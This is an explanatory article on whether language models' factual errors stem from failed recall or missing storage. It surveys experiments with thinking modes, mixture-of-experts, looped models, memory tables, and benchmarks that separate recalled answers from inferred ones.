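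Gemma 3 has no such training, so the team prompted it to write out its steps. It then gave at least one right answer for a question more often, but was consistently right less often. Writing more text may not be enough, and a model may need training to use thinking for recall.

*Thinking to Recall* tested the causes more directly, using Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, which can all run with thinking on or off. Each model answered each of 2,000 questions 100 times in each setting. Half the questions came from SimpleQA Verified and half from EntityQuestions, a set built from simple templates such as "Who is the author of [X]?".

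Thinking raised pass@k for every model on both sets, and the gain often grew with the number of tries. On SimpleQA Verified, it nearly doubled Qwen3-32B's pass@k at high values of *k*. If thinking only made likely answers more likely, the scores with thinking off should have caught up as the tries increased. Yue and colleagues had found the opposite pattern in mathematics, where reasoning training helped most on the first try and lost its advantage over many tries. But they compared models before and after training, whereas *Thinking to Recall* compared two settings of the same model.

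The study sums up each comparison in one number:

Ω = Σ (*k* / 5,050) × (pass@k with thinking − pass@k without) / pass@k without

where the sum runs over *k* from 1 to 100, and 5,050 is the total of those numbers. Ω is thus an average percentage gain that gives more weight to large *k*. About half the weight falls on values above 70. If thinking raised pass@k from 30% to 45% at every *k*, Ω would be 0.5.

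Ω was higher for weaker models. This is partly arithmetic, since a gain of 10 points is a 50% improvement on a score of 20% but only a 17% improvement on 60%. The study's explanation is that weaker models hold more facts they can't recall directly. Calderon and colleagues' data support this. Gemini 2.5 Flash had encoded but couldn't directly recall 46% of the facts, compared with 31% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Thinking recovered about 42% of these facts for each model, so Flash gained more points because it had more of them to recover.

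Breaking questions into parts doesn't seem to explain the gains. Questions in SimpleQA Verified labeled as reasoning or multi-step benefited no more than the others, although there were too few of them for a precise comparison.

The study found two other causes, both in experiments on Gemini 2.5 Flash. One is extra computation. The researchers replaced the model's thinking with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. This meaningless text raised accuracy on a single try from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. Writing the phrase only once helped less, so the benefit didn't come just from running the model in its thinking mode. Beyond about 2,000 tokens, more filler lowered accuracy on SimpleQA Verified.

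The other cause is that recalling related facts makes the answer easier to recall, which the researchers call *factual priming*. With thinking off, the model wrongly named the tenth king of Nepal as Jitari Malla. With thinking on, it listed the kings in order and reached the right one, Birendra. The researchers then extracted the facts from the thinking, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and supplied the rest to the model with thinking off. It again named Birendra. When they supplied filler of the same length instead, it named the seventh king.

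Fact lists worked better than filler on both sets of questions. On EntityQuestions, replacing the thinking with a fact list worked as well as keeping all of it. Some lists mentioned the answer, which could have given it away, but the lists kept an advantage when the researchers removed every mention.

Priming can also mislead a model, because the model may make up the related facts. The researchers used a search engine to check the facts in each thinking text. On SimpleQA Verified, the final answer was right 41.4% of the time when all the facts were correct and 26.4% of the time when at least one was false. This is partly because hard questions lead to more errors of both kinds, but a smaller difference remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same question. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) likewise found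 that thinking corrected some of the Qwen3 models' answers to trivia questions but changed others from right to wrong, and a net gain in score doesn't show these losses.

### Answers that never appear in a thousand tries

Some facts are so inaccessible that repeated attempts don't bring them out. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for such *hidden knowledge* by comparing what a model's output reveals with what its internal activity reveals. They defined knowledge as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones:

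*K* = correctly ordered pairs / all pairs of one right and one wrong answer

One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine, and Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%. The researchers paired each of two right answers with each of four wrong ones. The model's probabilities ranked the right answer higher in only three of the eight pairs. A simple classifier that read the model's internal activity, trained on other questions, did so in all eight. The model never produced the reference answer, "Volvo Buses", in 1,000 attempts.

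Gekhman and colleagues tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions. The classifier's *K* was on average 40% higher than the best score from the models' outputs (14% higher for Llama and 57% for Gemma). For about 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the reference answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it.

This shows that the models held information about answers they didn't give. But the researchers had to supply the missing answers themselves, and recognising a right answer takes less information than producing it. They also didn't test larger models, because the method needs so many samples.

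### Is recall now the main problem?

Calderon and colleagues conclude that recall, not storage, now limits the factual accuracy of the leading models. On their test, with thinking on, recall failures account for about three quarters of GPT-5's errors and nearly nine tenths of Gemini 3 Pro's. It is less clear how far this applies to facts outside the test.

Wikipedia is unusually well covered in training data, and other websites copy or restate much of it. Calderon and colleagues chose facts that models were likely to have encoded so that they could study small models too. Allen-Zhu and Li's estimates suggest that a trillion-parameter model has far more than enough room for English Wikipedia. We should therefore expect the leading models to have stored nearly all of these facts, and we can infer little from the result about local records, specialist manuals or other facts that appear in only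 a handful of documents. Thinking didn't help with the rarest facts in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, as we would expect if the models had never stored them.

The encoding test may also count some guesses as stored facts, because a hundred words of context can narrow down a place or date considerably for a capable model. The researchers tried to exclude guessable answers, and Gemma 3 1B's encoding score of 14% suggests that few of the remaining answers were easy to guess. A much larger model could still make better guesses from the same text.

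Calderon and colleagues' strict definition of knowing makes recall look worse than an ordinary test would. A model that reliably answers three of the four questions but fails one reversed question counts as not knowing the fact. By this standard, GPT-5 failed to directly recall about 35% of its encoded facts, but only 17% when the questions followed the order of the text.

A different method gives some support for the wider claim. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (*On the Tip of the Tongue*, 2026) gave models only the first token of the right answer and let them continue. They tested 16 open models, with 270 million to 72 billion parameters, on three sets of English questions, excluding questions with single-token answers. The hint corrected between a fifth and a half of a model's errors, depending on the model. For all but the three weakest models, the share was 40% to 50%, regardless of size.

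The first token of an answer can help a model guess the answer as well as remember it. Someone told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" could guess Paris. Sok and colleagues therefore gave models a right start and a wrong one that were about equally probable and suggested the same type of answer. Four models continued the right start more confidently in 60% to 67% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. This suggests the models held some information about the right answers, but the preference is modest, and some of the corrected errors were probably lucky guesses.

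Recall is probably the main problem for well-documented facts in the largest models, but missing knowledge is still a large part of the problem for small models and very obscure facts.

### What a low fact score says about size

If many wrong answers come from poor access to stored facts, developers should be able to raise a fact score without adding parameters or facts. Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond Reasoning* by using reinforcement learning to reward correct short answers given without thinking. They removed any test question about a fact that also appeared in training. The table shows accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into Google.

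| Qwen2.5 model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 21.4% | 34.1% |
| 14 billion | 25.2% | 41.9% |
| 32 billion | 27.9% | 42.1% |
| 72 billion | 34.6% | 49.6% |

After training, the 7-billion-parameter model scored about the same as a model ten times its size that hadn't had this training. Anyone judging size from these two scores would conclude that the models were equally large. The small model could already produce most of the answers before this training, since with 256 tries per question it nearly matched the trained version. Ordinary fine-tuning on the right answers raised its score by only about 2 points, so the gain didn't come simply from learning what kind of answer was expected.

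Size still mattered among models with the same training. The largest model led the smallest by 13 points before training and 15 points after. On SimpleQA, three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters got only about 4% to 5% of questions right before training and did no better afterwards. There were so few right answers to reward that we can't tell whether the facts were missing or present but very hard to retrieve.

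Later training can also lower a model's score on factual questions. In *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026), fine-tuning a model on questions from one specialist field cut its accuracy on general trivia from 65.0% to 44.0%. Its scores on two multiple-choice tests stayed the same or rose slightly. The parameter count hadn't changed, and the multiple-choice results suggest much of the knowledge was still there.

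Which of two models recalls more facts can depend on whether thinking is allowed. In Calderon and colleagues' data, GPT-4.1 recalled about 4 percentage points more of the facts than GPT-5 with thinking off, but GPT-5 led by about 7 points when facts that required thinking were also counted. Both models had encoded about 95% of the facts, so neither gap reflects a difference in how many they had stored.

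Right answers to obscure questions still set a rough lower limit on a model's size, but a low score doesn't set an upper limit. A low score is reasonable evidence that a model is small only if the models it is compared with had similar later training and use the same thinking setting, and if the questions ask for facts that the models can recall when they have stored them.

Researchers would come closer to measuring what a model stores if they counted the facts it encodes instead of those it recalls. Among the Gemma 3 models, the encoded share rose steadily with size, from 14% to 76%. But nearly all of the largest models score above 90% on the Wikipedia facts, so an encoding test that could tell them apart would need much rarer facts.

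## What happens when parameters and computation are varied separately?

Released models rarely differ in only one respect. DeepSeek's V4 Pro and Flash share most of their training, but Pro has more total parameters, which gives it more room for facts, and almost four times as many active parameters, so it does more computation on each token. Either difference could explain why Pro recalls more facts.

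In an ordinary model, parameters and computation increase together, because the model uses every parameter to process every token. Researchers have therefore designed models in which they can increase either one separately, and have trained them from scratch on the same data. In these experiments, recall depends mostly on the number of parameters, and reasoning depends more on computation. But extra parameters have also improved reasoning, sometimes by a lot, and extra computation has improved recall.

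### Adding parameters without adding computation

A language model is a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step, which transforms the vector (a list of numbers) that represents the current token. In a mixture-of-experts model, the feed-forward step has several alternative networks, called experts. A router scores each expert by multiplying the token's vector by a learned vector for that expert, then sends the token to the experts with the highest scores. If the router always picks two, going from 8 experts to 64 adds many parameters but very little computation per token.

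Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture of Parrots*, used such models to compare memorisation with reasoning. They began with a mathematical argument. Suppose a model has to memorise an arbitrary yes-or-no label for each of *n* inputs. As with founding dates, an ordinary model needs a number of parameters roughly proportional to *n*, and all of them are active. With *K* experts, the router can divide up the inputs so that each expert memorises only about *n*/*K* of them. If each token's vector has *m* numbers, then

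active parameters ≈ *n*/*K* + *Km*

where the second term is the cost of the router. For a million inputs, with *m* = 100 and *K* = 100, that comes to about 20,000 active parameters instead of a million, if we ignore constants and logarithmic factors.

Experts don't help in the same way with the simple reasoning problem of deciding whether a two-step path connects two points in a network. In a one-layer model, attention has to compress the relevant connections into a single vector before any expert can work on them. If the vector is too narrow, some of the information is lost, and adding experts can't restore it. The parameter count grows with the square of the vector's width, so a model with 64 experts is only about an eighth as wide as an ordinary model with the same total number of parameters. The proof covers only one-layer models, but experiments with 12 layers gave similar results.

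In one experiment, models memorised invented phone books of between 100,000 and 3 million entries. The size of the largest book a model could learn with at least 90% accuracy depended on the model's total parameters, and a model with 42 million active parameters beat an ordinary model with ten times as many. In another experiment, models had to find the shortest path through unfamiliar networks of 50 points. Adding experts helped little, and accuracy depended mainly on active parameters.

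Jelassi and colleagues then trained some models on about 65 billion tokens of general text and others on a similar amount of mathematics. On five sets of fact questions, models with the same total number of parameters scored about the same, regardless of how many were active. On commonsense and mathematics tests, the mixture-of-experts models did worse than ordinary models with the same total. The larger mixture-of-experts models also had a wider gap than ordinary models between their accuracy on mathematics problems from the training data and on new ones, which suggests that they had memorised more of the training problems.

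Among models that predicted text equally well, the mixture-of-experts models were better at recalling facts and about as good at reasoning, so the results above don't show that experts harm reasoning.

A larger experiment suggests that extra experts can improve reasoning a great deal. In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained an ordinary model with 4 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model with 27 billion. Both had 3.8 billion active parameters and were trained on the same 262 billion tokens in the same order. The extra parameters raised accuracy on the trivia set TriviaQA from 33.0% to 48.8%. Accuracy also rose from 15.2% to 28.3% on MATH, and from 35.5% to 58.4% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems.

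This result doesn't directly contradict *Mixture of Parrots*, whose main comparison was with ordinary models of the same total size. Cheng and colleagues didn't train an ordinary model with 27 billion parameters, which might have done better still at mathematics. But the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model's idle parameters hold only trivia. They presumably also store methods, definitions and familiar types of problem.

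Later work has tried to find the best level of *sparsity*, which *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025) defines as the share of experts that are inactive for a given token. A model that uses 2 of its 64 experts has a sparsity of 97%. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) found that, at each of five training budgets, sparser models could reach a lower loss, and that the best sparse models had more total parameters and fewer active ones. A developer who considered only loss would therefore make the model very sparse.

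In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) found that among models with the same training loss, those with more active computation reasoned better. Memorisation improved with more parameters, whereas reasoning did best at a particular ratio of training tokens to parameters. Adding experts without adding training data could therefore eventually make reasoning worse.

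### Adding computation without adding parameters

A *looped model* passes its vectors through the same layers several times. Four layers used six times do as much computation as 24 separate layers, with a sixth of the layer parameters. Looping therefore lets depth change without changing the parameter count, as *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (2026) explains. Thinking also adds computation without adding parameters, but it requires the model to write more text. Looping adds the computation before the model produces each token.

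Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, first tested looping on addition. Models had to add 32 three-digit numbers and give the total without writing out any steps. A model with one layer used once got none of the sums right. A model with one layer used 12 times got 99.6% right, close to the 100% of a model with 12 separate layers. Addition evidently needs many steps of computation but few parameters.

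They then trained language models on 250 billion tokens of text. The full model had 24 separate layers and about a billion parameters. The table compares it with models that have fewer separate layers, both looped and unlooped.

| Model | Closed-book facts | Mathematics word problems | Simple reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 separate layers | 11.2% | 29.3% | 47.5% |
| 12 layers, used once | 8.2% | 26.7% | 35.7% |
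| 12 layers, used twice | 9.3% | 34.3% | 51.2% |
| 4 layers, used once | 1.8% | 9.7% | 19.4% |
| 4 layers, used six times | 6.7% | 24.8% | 56.9% |

The simple reasoning problems need no outside knowledge. A typical one sets *a* = 1, *b* = 2, *c* = *a* and *d* = *b*, and asks for *d*. To compare the columns, Saunshi and colleagues calculated how much of the gap between the short model and the full one looping closed:

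share of gap closed = (looped − short) / (full − short)

Looping the four-layer model helped reasoning more than recall. It closed 52% of the gap with the full model on facts, 77% on word problems and 133% on simple reasoning, where the looped model did better than the full one.

They did help recall, though. The four-layer model's score on facts more than tripled with no new parameters. Another design, which looped only the layers between the first and last, had as many parameters as the 12-layer model but scored 11.0% on facts, almost the same as the full model, and 28.3% on word problems. On this evidence alone, halving a model's parameters need not reduce the number of facts it recalls. But all these models answered few of the fact questions correctly, so a lack of room to store facts may not have limited them.

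Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested storage more directly in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, which introduced a family of looped models called Ouro. They repeated Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment with invented biographies on models of 1 million to 40 million parameters. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter with either one pass or four. Looping therefore didn't increase how much they could store, so the gains on fact questions in Saunshi and colleagues' experiment probably came from better access to stored facts.

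Looping made a large difference when models had to use what they had stored. In one task, models evaluated nested arithmetic expressions with up to 24 operations, again without writing out steps. All results were remainders after division by 23, so the basic facts formed a small table. On the longest expressions, two layers used once got 7.5% right, and the same two layers used six times got 78.0%. A model with 12 separate layers, which does as much computation as the looped model, got 34.8%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a looped model learns a repeated operation once, while an ordinary model has to learn it again in each layer that needs it.

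Another task asked questions that combined invented facts, such as who is the teacher of A's instructor. Looped models learned to answer three-step versions from fewer examples than an unlooped model with the same parameters. A theoretical result shows how looping could help with such chains. In an idealised model, each pass can join the chains already found end to end, which doubles the length the model can follow, so a chain of eight links takes three passes. The proof relies on a simpler form of attention than the Ouro models use, so it shows only one way looping might help.

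The released Ouro models fit the same pattern. With four passes, the 1.4-billion-parameter version beat the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on a set of competition mathematics problems (82.4% to 59.6%) but lost to it on MMLU (67.4% to 73.2%). This comparison has the same problem as others between released models, because the two had different training data, and Ouro's later training concentrated on mathematics and programming.

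Comparing the same Ouro model at different numbers of passes avoids that problem. Its MMLU score rose from 41.2% with one pass to 67.5% with four, and Zhu and colleagues report that reasoning-heavy subjects gained much more than knowledge-heavy ones. The score fell to 64.5% with eight passes, twice as many as in its main training, so developers can't keep improving a finished model just by looping it more.

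### Keeping rare facts in a separate memory

If rare facts mostly need storage, a model could keep them outside the parameters it uses all the time. Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues (2025) tried this at Apple in *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*. They built small models that always use one set of parameters and fetch an extra block from a large bank based on the text's topic.

To set up the bank, they sorted 3.2 billion training documents by topic into 16 groups, then split each group into 16 smaller ones, continuing to a fourth level. In the main experiments, every group in the top three levels had its own block of parameters. For a question about a chemical element, the model might use one block for science, one for chemistry and one for the elements. During training, a document changes only the blocks for its own groups, so text on unrelated subjects can't overwrite a rare fact.

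The smallest model had 160 million parameters and fetched a block of 18 million more from a bank of 4.6 billion. As a control, Pouransari and colleagues trained a general-purpose block of the same size, which the model could use for every question. The two versions do the same computation and differ only in whether the extra parameters suit the topic. On tests of specific knowledge, such as trivia, fetched blocks beat the general block by 4.6 percentage points. The advantage was 4.1 points with a main model of 410 million parameters and 3.6 points with one of 1.4 billion. On tests of reading and everyday language, it was under one point at all three sizes.

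The effect was largest for the rarest facts. When asked for the atomic numbers of the elements that appear least often in the training data, the 1.4-billion-parameter model was right 17% of the time without the memory and 83% with it. In the 410-million-parameter model, blocking the one-sixteenth of the memory bank that best matched the question cut accuracy on atomic numbers from 70% to 20%. The facts were evidently concentrated in the blocks for their topic.

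These experiments show that rare facts can be stored largely separately from a model's general abilities. They provide little evidence about difficult reasoning, which Pouransari and colleagues left to future work.

### Did DeepSeek's lookup memory improve reasoning?

Cheng and colleagues, who work at DeepSeek and Peking University, designed a different kind of memory, called Engram. It is a large table of vectors, and the last two or three tokens of the text determine which entries the model reads. Finding an entry takes almost no computation. The same few words can mean different things, so a gate controls how much of each entry the model uses:

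gate = σ(*h* · *k* / √*d*)

Here *h* represents the context so far, *k* represents the entry, *d* is the length of these vectors, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. If the entry doesn't fit the context, the gate should be close to 0.

To test the design, Cheng and colleagues took their 27-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, removed 17 of the 72 experts that the router chose among in each layer, and used the freed parameters for a lookup table. Total parameters, active parameters and training data stayed the same. They also trained a version with a larger table, bringing the total to 40 billion parameters.

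| Test | Experts only (27 billion) | With lookup table (27 billion) | With larger table (40 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (facts) | 48.8% | 50.7% | 51.8% |
| PopQA (facts) | 19.2% | 19.4% | 21.2% |
| MMLU (mixed) | 57.4% | 60.4% | 60.6% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mostly reasoning) | 50.9% | 55.9% | 57.5% |
| MATH | 28.3% | 30.7% | 30.6% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 37.8% | 40.8% | 38.4% |

The lookup table raised scores by 5.0 points on BIG-Bench Hard and 2.4 on MATH, compared with 1.9 on TriviaQA and 0.2 on PopQA. If memory helped only with facts, TriviaQA and PopQA should have improved the most.

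Cheng and colleagues suggest that this happens because the table frees layers for other work. An ordinary model has to assemble the meaning of a familiar name from its parts. In an example they cite from earlier research, a model reading "Diana, Princess of Wales" represented the last word as a country in its first few layers, then as a royal title, and as Diana herself only in the sixth layer. A lookup could supply much of this meaning at once and leave more layers for reasoning.

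Measurements inside the models support part of this account. With the table, the early layers came closer to the model's final prediction, and the fifth layer's vectors most resembled those of roughly the twelfth layer in the model without the table. But Cheng and colleagues compared the vectors at the ends of names, where a lookup table should help most. They didn't show that the model used the freed layers to solve mathematics problems.

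The comparison also changed the type of parameters but not their number, so it can't show that storing more improves reasoning. Enlarging the table is a better test of that. It raised the fact scores and the BIG-Bench Hard score by 1 to 2 points each, left MATH unchanged and lowered HumanEval by 2.4 points, which is only about four of its 164 problems. Cheng and colleagues think the larger table needed more training.

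Switching off the table after training gave a much sharper division. The model kept only 29% of its original score on TriviaQA, but between 81% and 93% on reading tests, where the answer is in the text. Because the model had never trained without its table, the test may exaggerate how much the model depends on the table. For the same reason, Cheng and colleagues didn't draw conclusions about tasks that mix several abilities.

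In Engram, a better way of storing common phrases and names seems to have improved both factual recall and reasoning. This is strong evidence against the idea that the two compete for the same parameters, so that any gain in one is a loss in the other.

### A larger model or more data?

Developers with a fixed budget also have to choose between a larger model and more training text. The computation needed for training is roughly

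*C* ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

so a model with twice as many parameters can train on only half as many tokens. With a budget of 6 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations, a developer could train a 100-million-parameter model on 10 billion tokens or a 200-million-parameter one on 5 billion.

Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025), in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, looked for the best balance of model size and training data at nine compute budgets, using models of 40 million to 8 billion parameters. They measured the loss on the correct answers to 19 sets of questions about knowledge or programming. The best models for knowledge questions were larger than the usual rule for general text suggests, while the best models for programming were smaller and trained on more data.

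The mix of training text explained part of this difference. About 58% of the text was rich in factual knowledge and only 20% was code, so a model might have needed more tokens to see enough code. When Roberts and colleagues varied both shares widely, the best model size for programming rose with the share of code. But when knowledge and code made up equal shares, knowledge still favoured larger models. Roberts and colleagues suggest that code is easier to compress than facts.

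Roberts and colleagues had enough compute to vary the mix only at the smallest budget. The preference for larger models on knowledge questions was strongest at low budgets, so it may be weaker in models the size of today's largest. They used programming to stand in for reasoning in general, and acknowledge that other kinds of reasoning may behave differently.

### How far the results apply to the largest models

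Cheng and colleagues' largest model had only a fortieth of V4 Pro's parameters and trained on less than a hundredth as much text. The looped models in the storage test had at most 40 million parameters. Looping probably adds no storage in larger models either, because that result agrees with the counting argument that any set of parameters can hold only a limited amount. It is much less certain that reasoning in larger models stops benefiting from extra experts, especially since the experts in Cheng and colleagues' models helped so much with mathematics.

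Most of these experiments also left out reasoning training. Zhu and colleagues tried reinforcement learning on Ouro, but it brought no significant improvement, partly because their software couldn't handle a varying number of passes. Writing out steps may make up for having few active parameters by letting a model work out over thousands of tokens what it can't work out in one pass. V4 Pro uses only about 3% of its parameters for each token, yet thinking greatly improves its programming.

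The studies disagree about which tests measure reasoning. Jelassi and colleagues count ARC (a set of school science questions), HellaSwag, PIQA and OpenBookQA as reasoning tests, while Pouransari and colleagues count all four as tests of specific knowledge. Engram's gain of 3.7 points on the harder part of ARC is one of the improvements that Cheng and colleagues credit to better reasoning, but under Pouransari and colleagues' grouping it would be a gain in knowledge.

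## Which test questions show whether an answer was recalled or inferred?

People outside the labs can't retrain a commercial model with more parameters or fewer layers, but they can change the test questions. Some changes should lower a model's score a great deal if it recalls its answers, but much less if it works them out. The table compares five methods based on this idea.

| Method | What stays the same | What changes | Result if recall matters most | Result if inference matters most |
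|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search on and off | Model and questions | Access to outside documents | Search repairs most errors | Search repairs few errors |
| Altered problems | Type of problem | Numbers, wording or a rule | Score falls | Score holds |
| Invented names | Structure of the text and steps needed | People, places, dates and figures | Score falls, and wrong answers match the original text | Score holds |
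| Unstated combinations | Facts the model already knows | Whether any document combines them | Model fails without thinking | Model gets some right without thinking |
| Sorted questions | Model and exam | Type of question | Lead over other models comes from knowledge questions | Lead comes from reasoning questions |

Turning thinking on and off is less useful for this purpose, because thinking also helps models recall facts.

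### Turning search on and off

Running a model on the same questions with and without search shows what share of its errors retrieval can repair:

share repaired = (score with search − closed-book score) / (100% − closed-book score)

Models with tools score almost perfectly on SimpleQA Verified, so nearly all closed-book errors on it are failures to recall a fact.

Harder exams give a different result. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) introduced 2,500 questions written by specialists in dozens of subjects. In November 2025 Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro scored 37.5% on it without tools and 45.8% with search and code execution. The tools eliminated 8.3 of the 62.5 percentage points of error, or about 13%, and some of that improvement may have come from running code rather than finding facts.

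We can't conclude that the other 87% were failures of reasoning. A model may search for the wrong thing, some specialist facts are hard to find online, and a few of the exam's answers are wrong. A large share of repaired errors can also be misleading. A search may supply a fact that is already in the model's parameters, since models fail to recall many facts they have encoded. And because the questions on Humanity's Last Exam are public, a search may turn up a worked solution, which gives the model the reasoning as well as the fact.

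Comparing a model's answers with and without search is more informative for single questions than for a whole exam. Scale AI, which built Humanity's Last Exam with the Center for AI Safety, looked for questions that models answered correctly only with search, then checked them by hand to find those that only required looking something up. Questions that a model gets wrong both ways are better candidates for failures of reasoning, provided the questions are sound. Faulty questions matter more as scores rise. In September 2026 Scale Labs cleaned the question set again and replaced some questions, because the best models may have been approaching its noise ceiling, the score beyond which faulty questions prevent further improvement.

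### Changing the rules or the numbers

In base nine, 35 + 26 is 62. The digits 5 and 6 make eleven, which is one nine and two left over, so we write 2 and carry 1. Someone who understands carrying can work this out. A model that has only memorised sums in base ten will probably answer 61.

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) used changes of this kind in 11 tasks, including arithmetic in unusual bases, a version of Python that counts list positions from one instead of zero, and chess with the knights and bishops swapped at the start. It also included simple questions to check that a model had understood the new rule. GPT-4 usually did better than chance under the altered rules but much worse than under the normal ones.

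GPT-4's higher error rate in base nine is weaker evidence of recall than it may seem. People who learned to add in base ten also make more mistakes in base nine, because they have had less practice with it, even though they haven't memorised every base-ten sum. The results do show that GPT-4 hadn't learned a method of addition that worked equally well in every base.

Changing only the names and numbers in a problem is a fairer test, because the familiar method still works. *GSM-Symbolic*, by Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, turned 100 school arithmetic problems from GSM8K into templates and filled them with new names and numbers. Most models scored lower on the new versions. Some small open models lost several points, while the scores of strong models such as GPT-4o hardly changed.

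GSM-Symbolic added irrelevant remarks to grade-school math problems, for example that five of the kiwis someone had picked were smaller than average. Many models subtracted the five, and accuracy fell by up to 65%. These mistakes suggest that the models had learned to use every number in a problem, which is different from recalling an answer.

In 2024, Zhang, Da and colleagues published results on GSM1k, which uses entirely new problems instead of templates. People wrote its roughly 1,200 problems to match GSM8K in style and difficulty. A model that had memorised GSM8K should do worse on the new set. Some families of small models did, by up to 8 percentage points, but the leading models showed little or no drop. Small gaps on such a test are not good evidence of memorisation, because for a model that gets about 90% right, chance alone can easily produce a difference of 2 points between two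 sets of this size.

As of late 2026, the best models make few mistakes on simple problems, even when the wording is unfamiliar. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, arranged in groups of four close variants. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When they had to be consistently right across repeated tries and variants, the average fell to 85.8%.

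Scattered mistakes would produce much the same figure, so that fall is weak evidence of memorisation. A model that is right 97% of the time, independently on each of four tries, gets all four right 0.97<sup>4</sup>, or 89%, of the time. Also, 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images, which has little to do with stored facts or reasoning.

Unsolved problems are the most unfamiliar questions, because nobody has written down an answer for a model to memorise. Kelly and colleagues mention formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the motion of fluids. Models that contribute to such results must be inferring something. But we can't tell from this how a model arrived at its answer to an ordinary exam question, where recall may be easier.

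### Replacing real names with invented ones

*MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) extended the template method from short arithmetic problems to whole documents. The researchers took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous subjects, such as the Apollo programme, and prepared 12 questions about each. Then they replaced the people, places, organisations, dates and figures with invented ones and left the rest of the text unchanged. The model is always given the document, so in principle it needs no stored facts about the subject.

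One invented text describes the liberation of Velanthor in 1938 and the formation of the Sovereign Pact Stability Council in 1949. A question asks how many years passed between them. No model can recall the answer, 11, because neither event happened.

Careless replacement would make the texts contradict themselves. If an article reports 14 casualties, of whom 9 were injured and 5 died, the new numbers must still add up. Tighidet and colleagues wrote rules for such cases and used a program to pick numbers that satisfied them. The rules also kept events in order and values plausible, ruling out a lifespan of 800 years, for example. An AI agent drafted the templates and questions, and 15 people reviewed them over about 200 hours. Almost half the questions and answers needed changes. With ten invented versions of each document, the benchmark has 12,000 invented questions to compare with 1,200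 real ones.

A quarter of the questions ask only for something the text states. The rest require arithmetic, working with dates or some other inference. The replacement changes the right answer to a third of the questions and leaves it the same for another third. The remaining third ask for something the document doesn't contain, and the model should reply that it can't tell.

If familiarity helps models reason, they should do worse on the invented texts. The team also tested a more specific idea, that models skip the reasoning and give a memorised answer. They call this the *Strong Parametric Shortcut Hypothesis*. If it is true, a model that gets an invented question wrong should often give the answer to the original question instead. The *shortcut rate* is the share of wrong answers that match the original answer.

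The table shows results for all nine models. The first two columns of figures cover all questions, and the others cover only questions whose answer changes. The shortcut rate is for reasoning questions.

| Model | Real text | Invented text | Change on reasoning questions | Change on stated facts | Shortcut rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.7% | 92.3% | −7.8 | −3.1 | 2.0% |
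| GPT-OSS 120B | 93.7% | 90.3% | −8.0 | −7.8 | 1.3% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 91.8% | 88.8% | −6.6 | −5.0 | 1.2% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 90.8% | 87.7% | −7.0 | −7.0 | 2.2% |
| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | 89.1% | 86.3% | −6.5 | −5.4 | 2.3% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 87.3% | 85.9% | −6.5 | −4.2 | 1.1% |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 80.9% | 75.6% | −8.1 | −9.3 | 1.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.3% | 76.9% | −6.6 | −1.9 | 3.2% |
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct | 69.3% | 66.4% | −7.8 | −6.0 | 2.5% |

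Every model scored 6.5 to 8.1 points lower on reasoning questions when the text was invented, and all nine drops were statistically significant. The largest drop for any type of question was 15.7 points, for OLMo 3 7B Instruct on inferences that involved neither arithmetic nor dates. Drops on arithmetic were smaller, at most 7.2 points, perhaps because models are trained on so much arithmetic.

The results gave little support to the shortcut hypothesis, since only 1.0% to 3.2% of wrong answers matched the original answer. The invented names might have given the models nothing to remember, so the researchers also ran a test that kept the real names and changed only the numbers and dates. In the four models they tested this way, the rate was still only about 2% to 3%. Tighidet and colleagues conclude that familiarity helps models in some way other than letting them copy a memorised answer,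 but their results don't show how.

Much of the drop may have little to do with reasoning. Across the nine models, accuracy fell by an average of 7.2 points on reasoning questions and 5.5 points on questions that only asked for a fact stated in the text. For GPT-OSS 120B, the two drops were almost equal. The models may just be worse at keeping track of unfamiliar names.

If that were the whole explanation, models should also have struggled with reasoning questions whose answer stayed the same, but scores on those fell by only about 2 points on average, and the drop was significant for just three models. Memory may help most with the specific names and numbers in an answer. Template errors may also have given some invented questions wrong answers, which would matter mainly when the answer changes. The reviewers corrected 15 problematic questions in one check and may have missed others.

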